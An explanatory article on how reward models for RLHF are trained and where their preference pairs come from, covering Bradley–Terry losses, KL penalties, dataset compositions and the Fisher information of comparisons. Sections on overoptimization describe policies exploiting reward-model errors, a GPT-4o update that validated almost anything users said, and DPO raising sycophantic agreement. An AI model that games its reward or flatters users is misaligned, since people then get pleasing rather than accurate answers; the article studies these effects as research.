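# Where the response pairs for reward models come from: one policy or two checkpoints

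## How a reward model learns from pairs of responses

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its output. Annotators compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Developers train a second model, the reward model, on those choices to give any response a numerical score. They then use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model until its responses score higher. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes RLHF as now one part of "post-training", the set of methods that turn a model trained on raw text into a usable assistant. Developers fine-tune the model on example answers before RLHF, and more recently they have added reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Preference training is mostly used for qualities that no program can check,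 especially style and tone.

The two responses in each comparison can come from the current language model, from two checkpoints saved during its training, or from unrelated models. This choice affects the resulting reward model.

### From example answers to preference labels

Training starts from a model that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text. Given a question, this model might continue with more text of the same sort instead of answering. Developers first fine-tune it on example responses to produce a supervised model, or SFT model, which answers the question.

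But imitation has limits. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in a statistical survey also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that good examples are expensive and that qualities such as politeness or safety seldom have one correct answer that a person could write out. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) also point out in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that the fine-tuning objective doesn't distinguish between inventing a fact and picking the wrong synonym. People find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, so in the next stage they only compare answers.

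Developers sample two responses to a prompt. A language model in this setting is called a policy, meaning a probability distribution over responses, and two samples from the same policy usually differ. An annotator reads both responses and picks the better one. In Stiennon and colleagues' OpenAI project, the prompts were Reddit posts, the responses were summaries of fewer than 48 tokens, and the published dataset holds 64,832 comparisons. Even after careful training, the annotators agreed with the researchers only 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time.

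Some projects ask annotators to mark on a scale how strongly they prefer one response, though developers commonly reduce the answer to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 instruction-following model, annotators ranked four to nine responses per prompt, which gives six to 36 pairs. Lambert explains that pairs sharing a prompt are highly correlated, so the OpenAI team kept them together in one training batch to stop the reward model from overfitting. All of these methods produce relative labels. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of the same book, Lambert stresses that the chosen answer may well be wrong, since it only has to be better than the other answer in the pair.

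### The Bradley–Terry model

The annotator never writes down a score, so developers need some way to get from choices to numbers. Nearly all of them use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. Write r(A) for the score of response A to a given prompt. The assumption is that

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. The difference r(A) − r(B) is the margin. Annotators prefer A 50% of the time when the margin is 0, 73% when it is 1, and 88% when it is 2.

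If 73 of 100 annotators prefer A, the margin that fits is about 1, whether A is slightly better or much better. The margin measures how consistently annotators prefer a response, which can differ from how much better the response is. A typo that every annotator notices can produce a larger margin than a false claim that half of them miss.

The reward model itself is usually a language model with its final layer removed and a small new layer in its place, which outputs a single number. Stiennon and colleagues built theirs from the supervised model. Training minimises the average, over all labelled pairs, of the loss

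L = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

Suppose the reward model gives A a margin of 1 over B. The loss is 0.31 if the annotator chose A and 1.31 if the annotator chose B. The size of the loss's gradient with respect to the margin equals the probability the reward model gave to the opposite choice, which is 0.27 if the annotator chose A and 0.73 if the annotator chose B. A pair that the reward model already ranks correctly and with confidence therefore hardly changes it.

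Liu and colleagues show the structure with a simplified reward model, r = η·φ, where φ is a list of numerical features of the prompt and response and η is a list of weights. The margin becomes η·[φ(A) − φ(B)], and fitting the weights is ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' features. Any feature with the same value in both responses cancels out. For example, a pair of forty-word summaries gives no direct evidence about how annotators weigh length, however many people label it.

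Both responses in a pair also share a prompt, so adding the same constant to every score for that prompt doesn't change the loss. If two responses score 3 and 2, adding 100 to both leaves the margin at 1 and the predicted preference at 73%. The constant can differ between prompts. If r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x, then r(x, y) + c(x) fits the data equally well for any function c. A score of 5 on one prompt and 2 on another is therefore no evidence that the first response is better. A neural network shares its parameters across prompts and will settle on some set of offsets, but the preference labels provide no check on them.

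Researchers often set the overall zero point of the scores by convention. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged 0. Shifting every score by the same amount doesn't change the offsets between prompts. To determine those offsets, annotators would have to compare responses to different prompts, but ordinary RLHF data contains only comparisons within a prompt. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) recommends cross-prompt comparisons on theoretical grounds, because such pairs tend to differ more in quality and so are labeled more reliably.

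### Reinforcement learning under a KL penalty

After training the reward model, developers train the supervised model further by reinforcement learning, usually with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). The policy, which starts as the supervised model, generates a response, and the reward model scores it. The algorithm then raises the probability of responses that score better than expected.

Maximising the score alone would let the policy wander anywhere the score is high. Stiennon and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty, and most later work has kept it:

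R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π_RL(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x)].

Here π_RL(y|x) is the probability that the current policy gives to response y, and π_SFT(y|x) is the probability under the supervised model. The average of the logarithm of their ratio over the policy's own responses is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution has moved from another. The number β sets how heavily the score is penalized for this movement. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used β = 0.05. With that value, the penalty is 0.12 points of score for a response that has become ten times as probable as it was under the supervised model, and 0.35 points for one that has become a thousand times as probable.

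Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single way of answering, and it keeps the policy's responses reasonably similar to those in the reward model's training data.

*Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) states that the policy maximising this objective gives y a probability proportional to π_SFT(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Adding c(x) to every score for a prompt multiplies the weight of every response by the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities are normalised, so the missing constants don't affect the policy. The policy depends on the reward only through the differences between scores for the same prompt, which comparisons supply.

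The formula also shows roughly how far the policy can move from the supervised model. With β = 0.05, one extra point of score multiplies a response's odds relative to another response by e^20, or about 485 million. Training runs stop well short of this optimum, but a response that the supervised model would almost never write can still become typical if the reward model scores it a little higher than the rest.

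### Why scores fail on unfamiliar responses

A reward model can be quite accurate on responses that resemble its training pairs. The 6.7-billion-parameter reward model of Stiennon and colleagues approached the accuracy of a single human on held-out comparisons, but it was biased toward longer summaries. When annotators improved a summary with an edit that shortened it, other annotators preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, while the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

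Reinforcement learning unintentionally exploits weaknesses of this sort. Some sampled responses score well because they are good, and others because the reward model overrates them. The algorithm uses only the score, so it makes both kinds more probable. The updated policy then generates the next batch of samples. After many updates, it produces responses that were rare or absent among the labelled pairs, so the reward model's scores for them are extrapolations.

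Ackermann and colleagues formally describe this problem as a distribution shift, a mismatch between the data a model learns from and the data it later has to handle. No reward model of limited size can reproduce human preference everywhere, so training finds the best approximation on the supervised model's responses, which is generally different from the best approximation on the later policy's responses. Even unlimited labels on the supervised model's responses would not remove this difference. In their toy example, which uses a very small network as the reward model, the scores are accurate around the starting policy but become less accurate as the policy moves away, and true reward rises for a while and then declines.

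Researchers call it overoptimization when raising the reward model's score past some point lowers the real quality of responses. Lambert, in his chapter on over-optimization, distinguishes it from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized policy has become better at the task it was trained on, which was to get high scores from the reward model.

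Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the effect measurable by replacing the human annotators with a large "gold" reward model. Its scores counted as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs, held back a tenth for testing, trained smaller "proxy" reward models on the rest, and optimised policies against the proxies. As training went on, the gold score rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

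R(d) = d(α − β log d),

where α and β are fitted constants (this β has nothing to do with the penalty). More training pairs gave higher gold scores and less overoptimization, though below about 2,000 comparisons the proxies barely beat chance.

Gao and colleagues show that if the proxy's score were true quality plus well-behaved random noise, optimisation would partly select for the noise, but true quality would keep rising. The fall in true quality must therefore come from worse-behaved noise or from errors that change as the policy changes. Distribution shift is an obvious possible cause of such changing errors.

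A gold model is only a stand-in for human judges and may share flaws with the proxies, but the same pattern appears when people do the judging. Stiennon and colleagues trained policies against an early reward model with penalties of varying strength and had annotators compare the results with the reference summaries. Light optimisation helped, but under heavy optimisation the reward model's scores eventually became anti-correlated with the annotators' preferences. Lambert describes a similar effect outside the laboratory, in an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released on 25 April 2025 and withdrew three days later. The updated model would validate almost anything a user told it, even though the training run had looked good on OpenAI's own metrics.

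It is harder to say how much of this comes from distribution shift. Ackermann and colleagues tried to correct for the shift without new labels by giving more weight to old pairs that the current policy would be likely to produce. In one summarisation run, the policy's win rate against the reference summaries, as judged by a gold model, rose from 59.6% to 71.7%. About two thirds of that gain came from also measuring the KL penalty from a more recent policy, which alone raised the win rate to 67.5%. However, the run is a weak test of the full correction because they damped the weights almost to nothing to keep the estimates stable. It also used a single random seed.

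The KL penalty does not solve the problem either. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, it acted like early stopping. The policy moved less far from the original model, but its gold score at any given distance was no higher. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a theoretical post on the Alignment Forum, describes conditions under which a policy can maximise the proxy despite the penalty while its true quality stays, on average, the same as the original model's.

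The remaining option is to change the data. The most direct way is to sample new responses from the current policy and pay people to compare them, but Ackermann and colleagues set this aside as too slow and costly. Lambert estimates that a smaller contract for preference data costs around $500,000, with delivery spread over about six weeks. Buying more pairs of the same kind improves accuracy slowly. Stiennon and colleagues found that each doubling between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons added about 1.1% to the reward model's accuracy, which they measured on held-out comparisons, not on responses from a later policy. This raises the question of which two responses the annotator should see when the labelling budget is fixed.

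## Kinds of response pair and how laboratories have mixed them

The usual advice is to show annotators "on-policy" pairs. The term covers two separate properties: how closely the responses resemble what the current policy would write, and whether both come from the same source. An experiment that replaces two samples from the current policy with samples from two unrelated models changes both properties, so the result can't show which change mattered.

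### Closeness to the policy and a shared source

In reinforcement learning, data is strictly on-policy when the latest version of the policy generated it for the current update. Lambert notes that people who work with preference data use the term more loosely, for responses from the current family of models. Most reward models can only be trained on data that is on-policy in this looser sense, because annotators usually finish labeling before reinforcement learning starts. The exception is a project that keeps collecting labels during training, as Anthropic did for an early assistant in 2022.

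KL divergence is one way to measure how close two policies are. Stiennon and colleagues report the divergence of each of their RL policies from its supervised ancestor, with values from 1.8 to 19.0 nats (the unit of KL divergence when the logarithm is natural). On a geometric average, a summary from the closest policy was about six times as probable under that policy as under the supervised model. For the furthest policy, the factor was about 180 million. Samples from the supervised model are therefore a reasonable substitute for the closest policy's output but a poor one for the furthest policy's.

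In a same-policy pair, the developer samples both responses independently from one checkpoint with the same settings. Drawing A and then B is as likely as drawing B and then A, because both orders have probability π(A)·π(B). The first draw will therefore win about half of all comparisons, whatever the annotators value, provided its position on the screen is random. In the earlier feature notation, φ(A) − φ(B) averages zero over many such pairs, although it is rarely zero for any one of them. When the responses come from two different sources, the average can be far from zero, and someone who knew only which model wrote which response might predict the winner quite well.

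Real datasets contain every combination of the two properties. Two samples from the RL policy now in training share a source and are close to that policy. Stiennon and colleagues collected 4,037 such pairs from the most heavily optimised policy they had trained by then. Two samples from an obsolete model also share a source but are far from the current policy. Their dataset still included 5,386 pairs from a 750-million-parameter supervised model when they used it to train the reward model for a 6.7-billion-parameter policy.

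A cross-checkpoint pair has one response from the RL policy and one from its supervised ancestor, so the sources differ but both can be fairly close to the policy. Pairs from UltraFeedback, a popular public dataset, also mix sources, but those sources are distant from the policy. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) describes the dataset as containing four responses to each of 63,967 prompts, drawn from a pool of seventeen models that includes GPT-4 and Falcon-40B, and rated by GPT-4. A developer who uses it to train a reward model for a new language model is training on responses that the new model did not write.

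*Tulu 3* (2024), a report on an openly documented post-training recipe, uses "strictly on-policy" for data in which one response always comes from the supervised model being trained and the other comes from a different model. Under the definitions here, these are all cross-model pairs, though a reader could easily take the label to mean that both responses come from the supervised model. The Tülu 3 team used the pairs for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on them directly, without a reward model.

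### Borderline pairs

Some common kinds of pair are harder to classify, such as two responses sampled from one checkpoint at different temperatures. Sampling temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities from which the model draws each token, so changing it changes the distribution over responses, and hence the policy, even though the weights stay the same. Such a pair is therefore not a same-policy pair. The practical reason to exclude it is that the temperature can predict which response wins. Stiennon and colleagues found that their models did better at temperature 0 than at higher temperatures, so annotators would tend to prefer the response sampled at 0.

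The same reasoning applies to one checkpoint with two prompts. Lambert describes building a pair by asking a model for a poem about a goldfish, once with the instruction to start each sentence with the letter g and once without it. In the training example, both poems appear as responses to the prompt with the instruction, and the poem written to follow it is the chosen response. The prompt that produced each poem therefore determines its label before anyone compares the two.

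In best-of-N sampling, the developer draws N responses from the supervised model and keeps the one that a reward model scores highest. Stiennon and colleagues treat this as "effectively a mildly optimized policy requiring no training". They compute its KL divergence from the supervised model as log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 1.2 nats for N = 8 and 5.2 nats for N = 512.

When a best-of-8 response is paired with one more plain sample from the same model, the reward model that selected it scores it higher eight times in nine (ignoring ties), because each of the nine draws is equally likely to score highest. An annotator who labels this pair is checking whether that reward model ranked the two responses correctly, much as when comparing an RL policy with its ancestor. This isn't a same-policy pair, but two best-of-128 responses are one if the same reward model selected each from its own 128 draws.

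Developers can also select pairs after the responses have been rated. For UltraFeedback, Lambert describes a simple method of pairing the highest-rated response to a prompt with a random lower-rated one. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* used a stricter rule for its DPO runs. The chosen response needed an average rating of 5 out of 5, and the rejected one had to be at least two points lower. Even if a single policy had written all four responses, the chosen and rejected responses would not be two independent draws, because the rule discards pairs with similar ratings. The annotators' ratings determine which responses are kept, as the reward model's scores do in best-of-N. Training on every pair in a ranking, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, avoids this kind of selection.

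The term "cross-model pair" covers both closely related and unrelated models. Stiennon and colleagues trained three RL policies from the same supervised model against the same reward model, with penalty coefficients of 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05, and the policies ended 3.8, 9.4 and 19.0 nats from where they began. None of the three descends from another, so responses from any two of them form a cross-model pair, as do responses from GPT-4 and Falcon-40B. That label is technically right but not very informative, because the runs share their pretraining, fine-tuning examples and reward model. It is more useful to say that the sources differ but are closely related. Some later developers relied on pairs from two such runs, although the summarisation dataset contains none.

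A human-written response does not come from a checkpoint, so nobody can draw a second sample from the same author under the same conditions or compute the probability that the author would have written something else. Pairs with a human-written response belong with the cross-model pairs in that the sources differ, but it makes sense to count them separately. Human-written responses also vary in their distance from the policy. The reference summaries in the OpenAI project were the kind of text that fine-tuning had taught the supervised model to imitate. In Stanford SHP, which *Pref-CTRL* (2026) describes, humans wrote both responses. Each of its 385,800 samples pairs two comments on a Reddit post and treats the higher-rated one as preferred.

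### What Stiennon and colleagues collected

Stiennon and colleagues published a list of the sources used for each of their reward models, with the number of labels for every combination. The table groups their entries for the final reward model and adds sums and percentages calculated from their counts.

| Pair | Comparisons | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Model summary against a human-written reference | 28,242 | 43.6% |
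| Two samples from one supervised model | 17,783 | 27.5% |
| Two samples from one RL policy | 8,665 | 13.4% |
| Two best-of-N samples with the same N and reward model | 383 | 0.6% |
| 1.3-billion-parameter model (plain, best-of-N or RL) against a 6.7-billion-parameter supervised model | 3,319 | 5.1% |
| RL policy against best-of-N from its supervised ancestor | 2,485 | 3.8% |
| Plain sample against best-of-N from the same supervised model | 1,804 | 2.8% |
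| Two best-of-N samples with different N | 1,217 | 1.9% |
| RL policy against its supervised ancestor | 811 | 1.3% |
| Total | 64,709 | 100% |

The total is 123 short of the published figure of 64,832. Same-policy pairs come to 26,831, or 41% of the total. The list doesn't give the policies' sampling settings, so this count assumes that both samples in each pair used the same temperature. Another 9,636 comparisons, or 15%, pair responses from different models or sampling procedures.

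The human references appear so often partly for reasons unrelated to training the reward model. The researchers measured each policy by how often annotators preferred its summaries to the references. To check whether annotators' standards drifted over the months, they also included some comparisons of supervised samples with references in most batches and tracked the win rate, which stayed roughly constant. About three quarters of the reference comparisons (21,484) involve a plain sample from a supervised model.

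The mix changed during the project. The team trained the first reward model on 10,790 comparisons, almost exactly half between two samples from the supervised model and half between a sample and a reference summary. The last round of collection added 17,564 comparisons, and in 8,665 of them (49%) both summaries came from the same RL policy. The team therefore moved toward same-policy pairs from recent policies, but kept all the old labels in the training set. Across the whole dataset, only 14,680 comparisons (23%) include at least one summary from an RL policy.

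Stiennon and colleagues write that they "didn't have a systematic plan for which policies to sample from". They chose what seemed best at the time and expected a simpler scheme to give similar results. Their mix of pairs is therefore weak evidence about which pairs work best. The dataset is also harder to analyze because the kind of pair varied along with the date of collection, the experience of the annotators and the quality of the models.

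Only 811 pairs in the dataset compare an RL policy with its supervised ancestor, and they involve just two RL policies, the ones that ended 1.8 and 3.8 nats from their starting points. There are no direct comparisons of the policies at 9.4 and 19.0 nats with the supervised model they came from. Those two policies appear mostly in comparisons with themselves, of which there are 8,293. A researcher would therefore have to infer what annotators think of the changes made by heavy optimisation from comparisons with a third source, such as the human references or the larger supervised model.

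### InstructGPT, Llama 2 and Llama 3

In OpenAI's InstructGPT project, most comparisons were between responses from supervised policies, and a smaller part used responses from PPO policies. OpenAI could repeat the process, each time collecting new comparisons of responses from the best policy so far and training a new reward model.

Meta deliberately mixed sources for Llama 2 in 2023. Its annotators wrote a prompt and then chose between responses from two variants of the model, sampled at varying temperatures. Meta gave diversity as the reason. The data was collected in 14 stages, by Lambert's count, so the pairs stayed fairly close to the policy as it improved, even though the two responses in each pair came from different variants. For Llama 3 in 2024, Meta again gave annotators several models after each round and drew the two responses from different ones. The models could differ in their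 training data and alignment recipe, which gave them different strengths.

These pairs resemble those from two RL runs with a common ancestor. They are on-policy in Lambert's looser sense, because a recent model from the same family generated each response, but in neither project does "on-policy" mean two samples from one checkpoint.

### What developers published in 2025 and 2026

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a human-labelled dataset in unusual detail. The team at NVIDIA took prompts from public collections of chatbot conversations and generated responses with 17 openly licensed models that were popular in August 2024, from the two-billion-parameter Gemma to the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron 4. The pairs were cross-model by design, with the two responses to a prompt always coming from different models. Three to five annotators from a pool of more than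 6,400 judged each pair, and the team kept 40,476 comparisons.

Such pairs may produce clear winners because the models differ so much. The labels for general, scientific and coding prompts cluster at "better" in one direction or the other, while those for multilingual prompts cluster around a tie. Wang and colleagues suggest that the multilingual prompts, which date from before April 2023, may have been too easy to reveal differences between the models. But a different contractor supplied the multilingual annotators, who may have been more cautious. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

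NVIDIA has since trained reward models for its own language models on this dataset. The reward model for *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) used HelpSteer3 along with a synthetic blend of safety data and part of a collection of 140,000 votes from Arena, a website where visitors choose between the answers of two models. The reward model for *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) also used HelpSteer3 and Arena votes, plus "some more recently collected human preference data". The report's account of RLHF does not identify the models that wrote the responses in those newer pairs. HelpSteer3 is the best-documented part of the data, but the models behind it were about twenty months out of date by April 2026, when NVIDIA described this reward model. Its responses are therefore far from the policy's by any reasonable measure.

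For its next models, NVIDIA enlarged both the reward model and its training data. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that the team did this because larger policies increasingly exploited weaknesses in the reward model, especially a smaller one.

These are generative reward models, language models that read two responses together, reason about them in text, and then output a score for each and a ranking. They therefore need pairs during reinforcement learning as well as in their own training, whereas a Bradley–Terry reward model can score a single response. The reward model in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) was trained on cross-model pairs, but during reinforcement learning it compares every pair among the policy's own responses to a prompt. These responses probably differ less from each other than those in the cross-model pairs.

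NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) compares each of the policy's responses with one fixed response from Gemma 4 31B-it, a strong open model, whereas earlier training compared the policy's responses with one another in a cycle. The judged pairs are therefore cross-model too. This choice concerns how to use a reward model and isn't direct evidence about which pairs are best for training one, although the team also reports newly collected preference data in its training blend.

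*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes the most deliberate construction. Its reward model was trained on 82,000 pairs, about 50,000 of them from two HelpSteer datasets. For the rest, the team had a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3-0324, write the bad response and an earlier, weaker release of the same model, DeepSeek-V3, write the good one. One method was to give the stronger model a slightly off-topic prompt, so that it wrote a capable answer to the wrong question. A reward model trained on ordinary pairs of a strong and a weak model could do well just by recognising the stronger model's style, but in these pairs that shortcut always picks the bad response. The reason given in the report is that the pairs would otherwise be too easy.

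Recent recipes for DPO do the opposite and label each response by which model wrote it. Tülu 3 had collected responses from strong models to 271,000 prompts and used GPT-4o to score them, which cost around $10,000 according to *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025). That paper proposes taking every chosen response from a small model and every rejected response from an even smaller one, with no judge. *Olmo 3* (2025) adopted the idea for an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes 250,000 pairs for that model's DPO stage. Half of them pair a response from Qwen3-32B with one from Qwen3-0.6B. For the other half, GPT-4.1 picked the chosen and rejected responses from those of 23 open models.

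The sycophancy paper found that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 more than doubled its rate of sycophantic agreement during DPO, and that training only on the Qwen pairs produced a higher rate than training only on the GPT-judged pairs. This result is about DPO, and a reward model might respond differently. But it fits the concern that when the preferred response always comes from the same source, a model can learn any habit that distinguishes that source, including habits nobody meant to reward.

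Much less is public about the largest commercial models. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it, and that the balance between human and AI labels in the latest models is unknown. He also shows a ChatGPT screen with two answers from different beta models for him to choose between. The answers were very similar in content. Companies can use such votes to train a later model or only to compare the two versions, and users cannot tell which.

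## How much one comparison can teach

Lambert's two ChatGPT answers were so alike that a vote between them would make poor training data. A vote between a careful answer and gibberish would also be poor data, because the result is predictable. Useful comparisons fall between these extremes, and a standard statistical calculation shows roughly where.

### Three meanings of "informative"

Suppose a share p of annotators would prefer response A to response B. People call a label on this pair informative for at least three reasons.

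Some mean that the label is reliable. The chance that a single annotator sides with the majority is the larger of p and 1 − p, so it runs from 50% on an evenly split pair to 100% on an obvious one. Others mean that the label is unpredictable. The usual measure of that is entropy,

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which is 1 bit for an even split and 0 for a certainty. Reliability and entropy pull in opposite directions. When p is 0.92, one label matches the majority 92% of the time and its entropy is only 0.40 bits. A team that throws out the pairs on which annotators disagree and a team that goes looking for them can therefore both claim to be collecting informative data.

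Neither measure accounts for what the responses contain. If both responses are the same sentence, annotators will split evenly and each label will have a full bit of entropy, but even a million such labels would not change the reward model. A label is useful for training to the extent that it narrows the range of plausible values for the reward model's parameters. Fisher information measures this narrowing, and from here on "information" means Fisher information.

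*Accelerated Experimental Design for Pairwise Comparisons* (2019) treats entropy, Fisher information and mutual information (the expected drop in uncertainty about the parameters) as separate objectives for choosing pairs. It describes entropy as a kind of point estimate of mutual information, because the calculation uses a single best guess at the parameters. Entropy therefore can't distinguish a pair that truly divides annotators from one whose outcome is unclear only because there is too little data so far.

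### The Fisher information of a comparison

Take the simplified reward model from earlier, r = η·φ, and write δ for the difference in features between the two responses, φ(A) − φ(B), so that p = σ(η·δ). Let a be 1 if the annotator chooses A and 0 if the annotator chooses B. The log-likelihood of the label is

a log p + (1 − a) log(1 − p),

and its derivative with respect to the weights η works out to (a − p)δ. Fisher information is the average of this derivative multiplied by its own transpose. The average of (a − p)² is p(1 − p), the variance of a yes-or-no outcome, and δ doesn't depend on the label. So the information in one comparison is

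I = p(1 − p) δδᵀ.

With two features, δδᵀ is a two-by-two table with the squared difference in each feature on the diagonal and the product of the two differences off it. The tables for independent labels can be summed, and with enough labels the inverse of the sum approximates the covariance of the errors in the estimated weights. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) applies the same formula to the last layer of a neural reward model, where the score is a weighted sum of the layer's inputs.

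A comparison provides little information if either factor is close to zero. Near-identical responses have δ close to zero, so the label adds almost nothing, however carefully the annotator reads. When one response is clearly better, δ may be large, but p(1 − p) is close to zero.

The trade-off is easiest to see with a single feature whose true weight is 1. The last column of the table gives the number of labels needed to estimate that weight with a standard error of 0.1.

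| Difference δ | Share preferring A | Information per label | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.06 | 1,700 |
| 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 510 |
| 2.4 | 0.92 | 0.44 | 230 |
| 5.0 | 0.993 | 0.17 | 600 |

Information peaks near δ = 2.4, where about 92% of annotators choose the same response. A developer who picked pairs by entropy would choose the smallest differences available, which are the least useful pairs in this one-feature case.

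The best difference also depends on the weight, which the developer is trying to learn. If the true weight were 2 instead of 1, the peak would move to δ = 1.2, and a pair with δ = 2.4 would carry less than half as much information as a pair at the peak. Statisticians call a design "locally optimal" when it is best only for particular values of the unknown parameters, and *The semi-algebraic geometry of saturated optimal designs for the Bradley-Terry model* (2019) uses optimality in this sense. In practice, developers have to label some pairs, estimate the weight, and use the estimate to choose the next pairs.

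With several features, an evenly split pair can still be useful. Suppose A is more accurate, B is shorter, and half of the annotators prefer each. Then p(1 − p) is at its maximum of 0.25 and δ is large, so the label is very informative about how people trade accuracy against brevity. A split vote between two near-copies produces the same label data, so only the features can distinguish the two cases.

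### Pairs from one policy and from two

The formula applies to a single pair, so comparing ways of collecting pairs means averaging over the pairs that each would produce. For a given prompt, let the features of the RL policy's responses have mean μ₁ and covariance matrix Σ₁, and let μ₀ and Σ₀ be the same quantities for its supervised ancestor. Leave p(1 − p) aside for the moment. When both responses are independent samples from the RL policy, the means cancel and the variances add:

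average δδᵀ = 2Σ₁.

When one response comes from each model, the means don't cancel:

average δδᵀ = Σ₀ + Σ₁ + (μ₁ − μ₀)(μ₁ − μ₀)ᵀ.

The final term comes from the change of checkpoint. For any one prompt, it adds information along only one direction in feature space, the direction in which training moved the average response.

This constructed example has two features, quality and length, which are uncorrelated within each model's responses. For the supervised model, both features have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Reinforcement learning has made the responses somewhat better, much longer and less varied, so for the RL policy, quality has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25, and length has a mean of 2 and a variance of 0.1.

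| Pair | Quality entry | Length entry | Off-diagonal entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two samples from the RL policy | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| RL policy against supervised model | 1.5 | 5.1 | 1.0 |
| Two samples from the supervised model | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |

The cross-checkpoint pair's quality entry is three times as large as that of the same-policy pair from the RL policy, and its length entry is about 25 times as large. But the shift between checkpoints supplies only 0.25 of the 1.5 in the quality entry, while the supervised model's own variety supplies 1.0. Two samples from the supervised model give an even larger quality entry. The shift supplies most of the length entry, 4.0 of the 5.1.

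The off-diagonal entry is 1.0 because RL responses in this example are usually both better and longer. An annotator's preference for one therefore only partly shows whether they value quality or length. If the developer has to estimate both weights at once, the information about quality drops from 1.5 to 1.5 − 1.0²/5.1, or about 1.3. The loss is small because the responses vary enough around their averages to distinguish the two features. If each model instead gave one fixed response per prompt, only the shift would remain, with diagonal entries of 0.25 and 4.0. The information about quality would then be 0.25 − 1.0²/4.0, or zero, and no number of labels could separate the two features unless the shift took different directions on different prompts.

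The example leaves out the factor p(1 − p), which shrinks as a pair becomes more lopsided. If annotators give quality a weight of 1 and ignore length, the average cross-checkpoint margin is 0.5, where p(1 − p) is 0.235, compared with 0.25 for an even pair. This hardly changes the comparison, but a strong annotator bias toward length would push p toward 1 and shrink the cross-checkpoint entries much more. The calculation also assumes that one set of weights fits both models' responses, which the argument for sampling from the current policy gives reason to doubt.

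### How often people agree

The missing factor, p(1 − p), can be estimated from the annotator disagreement rate, which projects do measure. If two annotators picked at random judge independently, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which equals 1 − 2p(1 − p). The average of p(1 − p) over a set of pairs is therefore half the disagreement rate.

Stiennon and colleagues report that their researchers agreed with one another about 65% of the time on the hardest summary comparisons, which were between two high-temperature samples from a single RL policy. They agreed about 80% of the time on the easiest, which were between a high-temperature sample from a supervised model and a human-written reference. The corresponding averages of p(1 − p) are 0.175 and 0.10. Labels on the easier pairs are more reliable, but each carries more information than a label on a harder pair only if its squared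 feature difference is more than 1.75 times as large. A person and a model probably write differently enough for that, but nobody measured the difference.

Neither rate compares an RL policy with its supervised ancestor. A human author can differ from a supervised model in ways that reinforcement learning wouldn't reproduce, so the 80% may not apply to cross-checkpoint pairs, though writers sometimes use it as a rough figure for them.

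A better-controlled comparison in the same appendix uses pairs sampled at temperature 0.7 from each of two 6.7-billion-parameter models. Annotators agreed with each other 70.8% of the time on pairs from the supervised model and 60.4% of the time on pairs from the RL policy, but the standard errors are 2.6 and 5.9 percentage points, so this difference could be chance. The reward model's agreement with annotators also fell, from 69.7% to 62.3%, with smaller standard errors of 1.1 and 2.1 points. Reinforcement learning may have made the policy's responses more similar in quality, as in the constructed example. Another possible explanation for the reward model's drop is that it scores the RL policy's responses less accurately.

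These rates don't justify discarding the difficult pairs. Stiennon and colleagues found that low-confidence labels were less useful than confident ones, but leaving them out still made the reward model worse. Dropping the annotators who agreed least with the researchers did not help either.

Paying several people to label the same pair is not obviously worth it either. A majority of three annotators agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, compared with 72% for one annotator. But using those three labels on three different pairs gives information along three δs instead of one. The OpenAI team usually bought one label per comparison so that it could cover more comparisons.

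### Measuring information in existing datasets

Developers who use public data can't choose the pairs, but they can try to estimate how informative the pairs are. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) proposed simple measures of this and tried them on four datasets, including UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained reward models from base models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters.

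They measured a pair's information content by the similarity between its two responses. They turned each response into a vector with a sentence-embedding model and computed the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. HH-RLHF, whose responses come from models of one family, had far more near-duplicate pairs than UltraFeedback, whose responses come from a pool of unrelated models. The researchers classed pairs with a cosine below 0.8 as "high information", trained reward models on those pairs alone, and compared them with reward models trained on a random sample of the same size.

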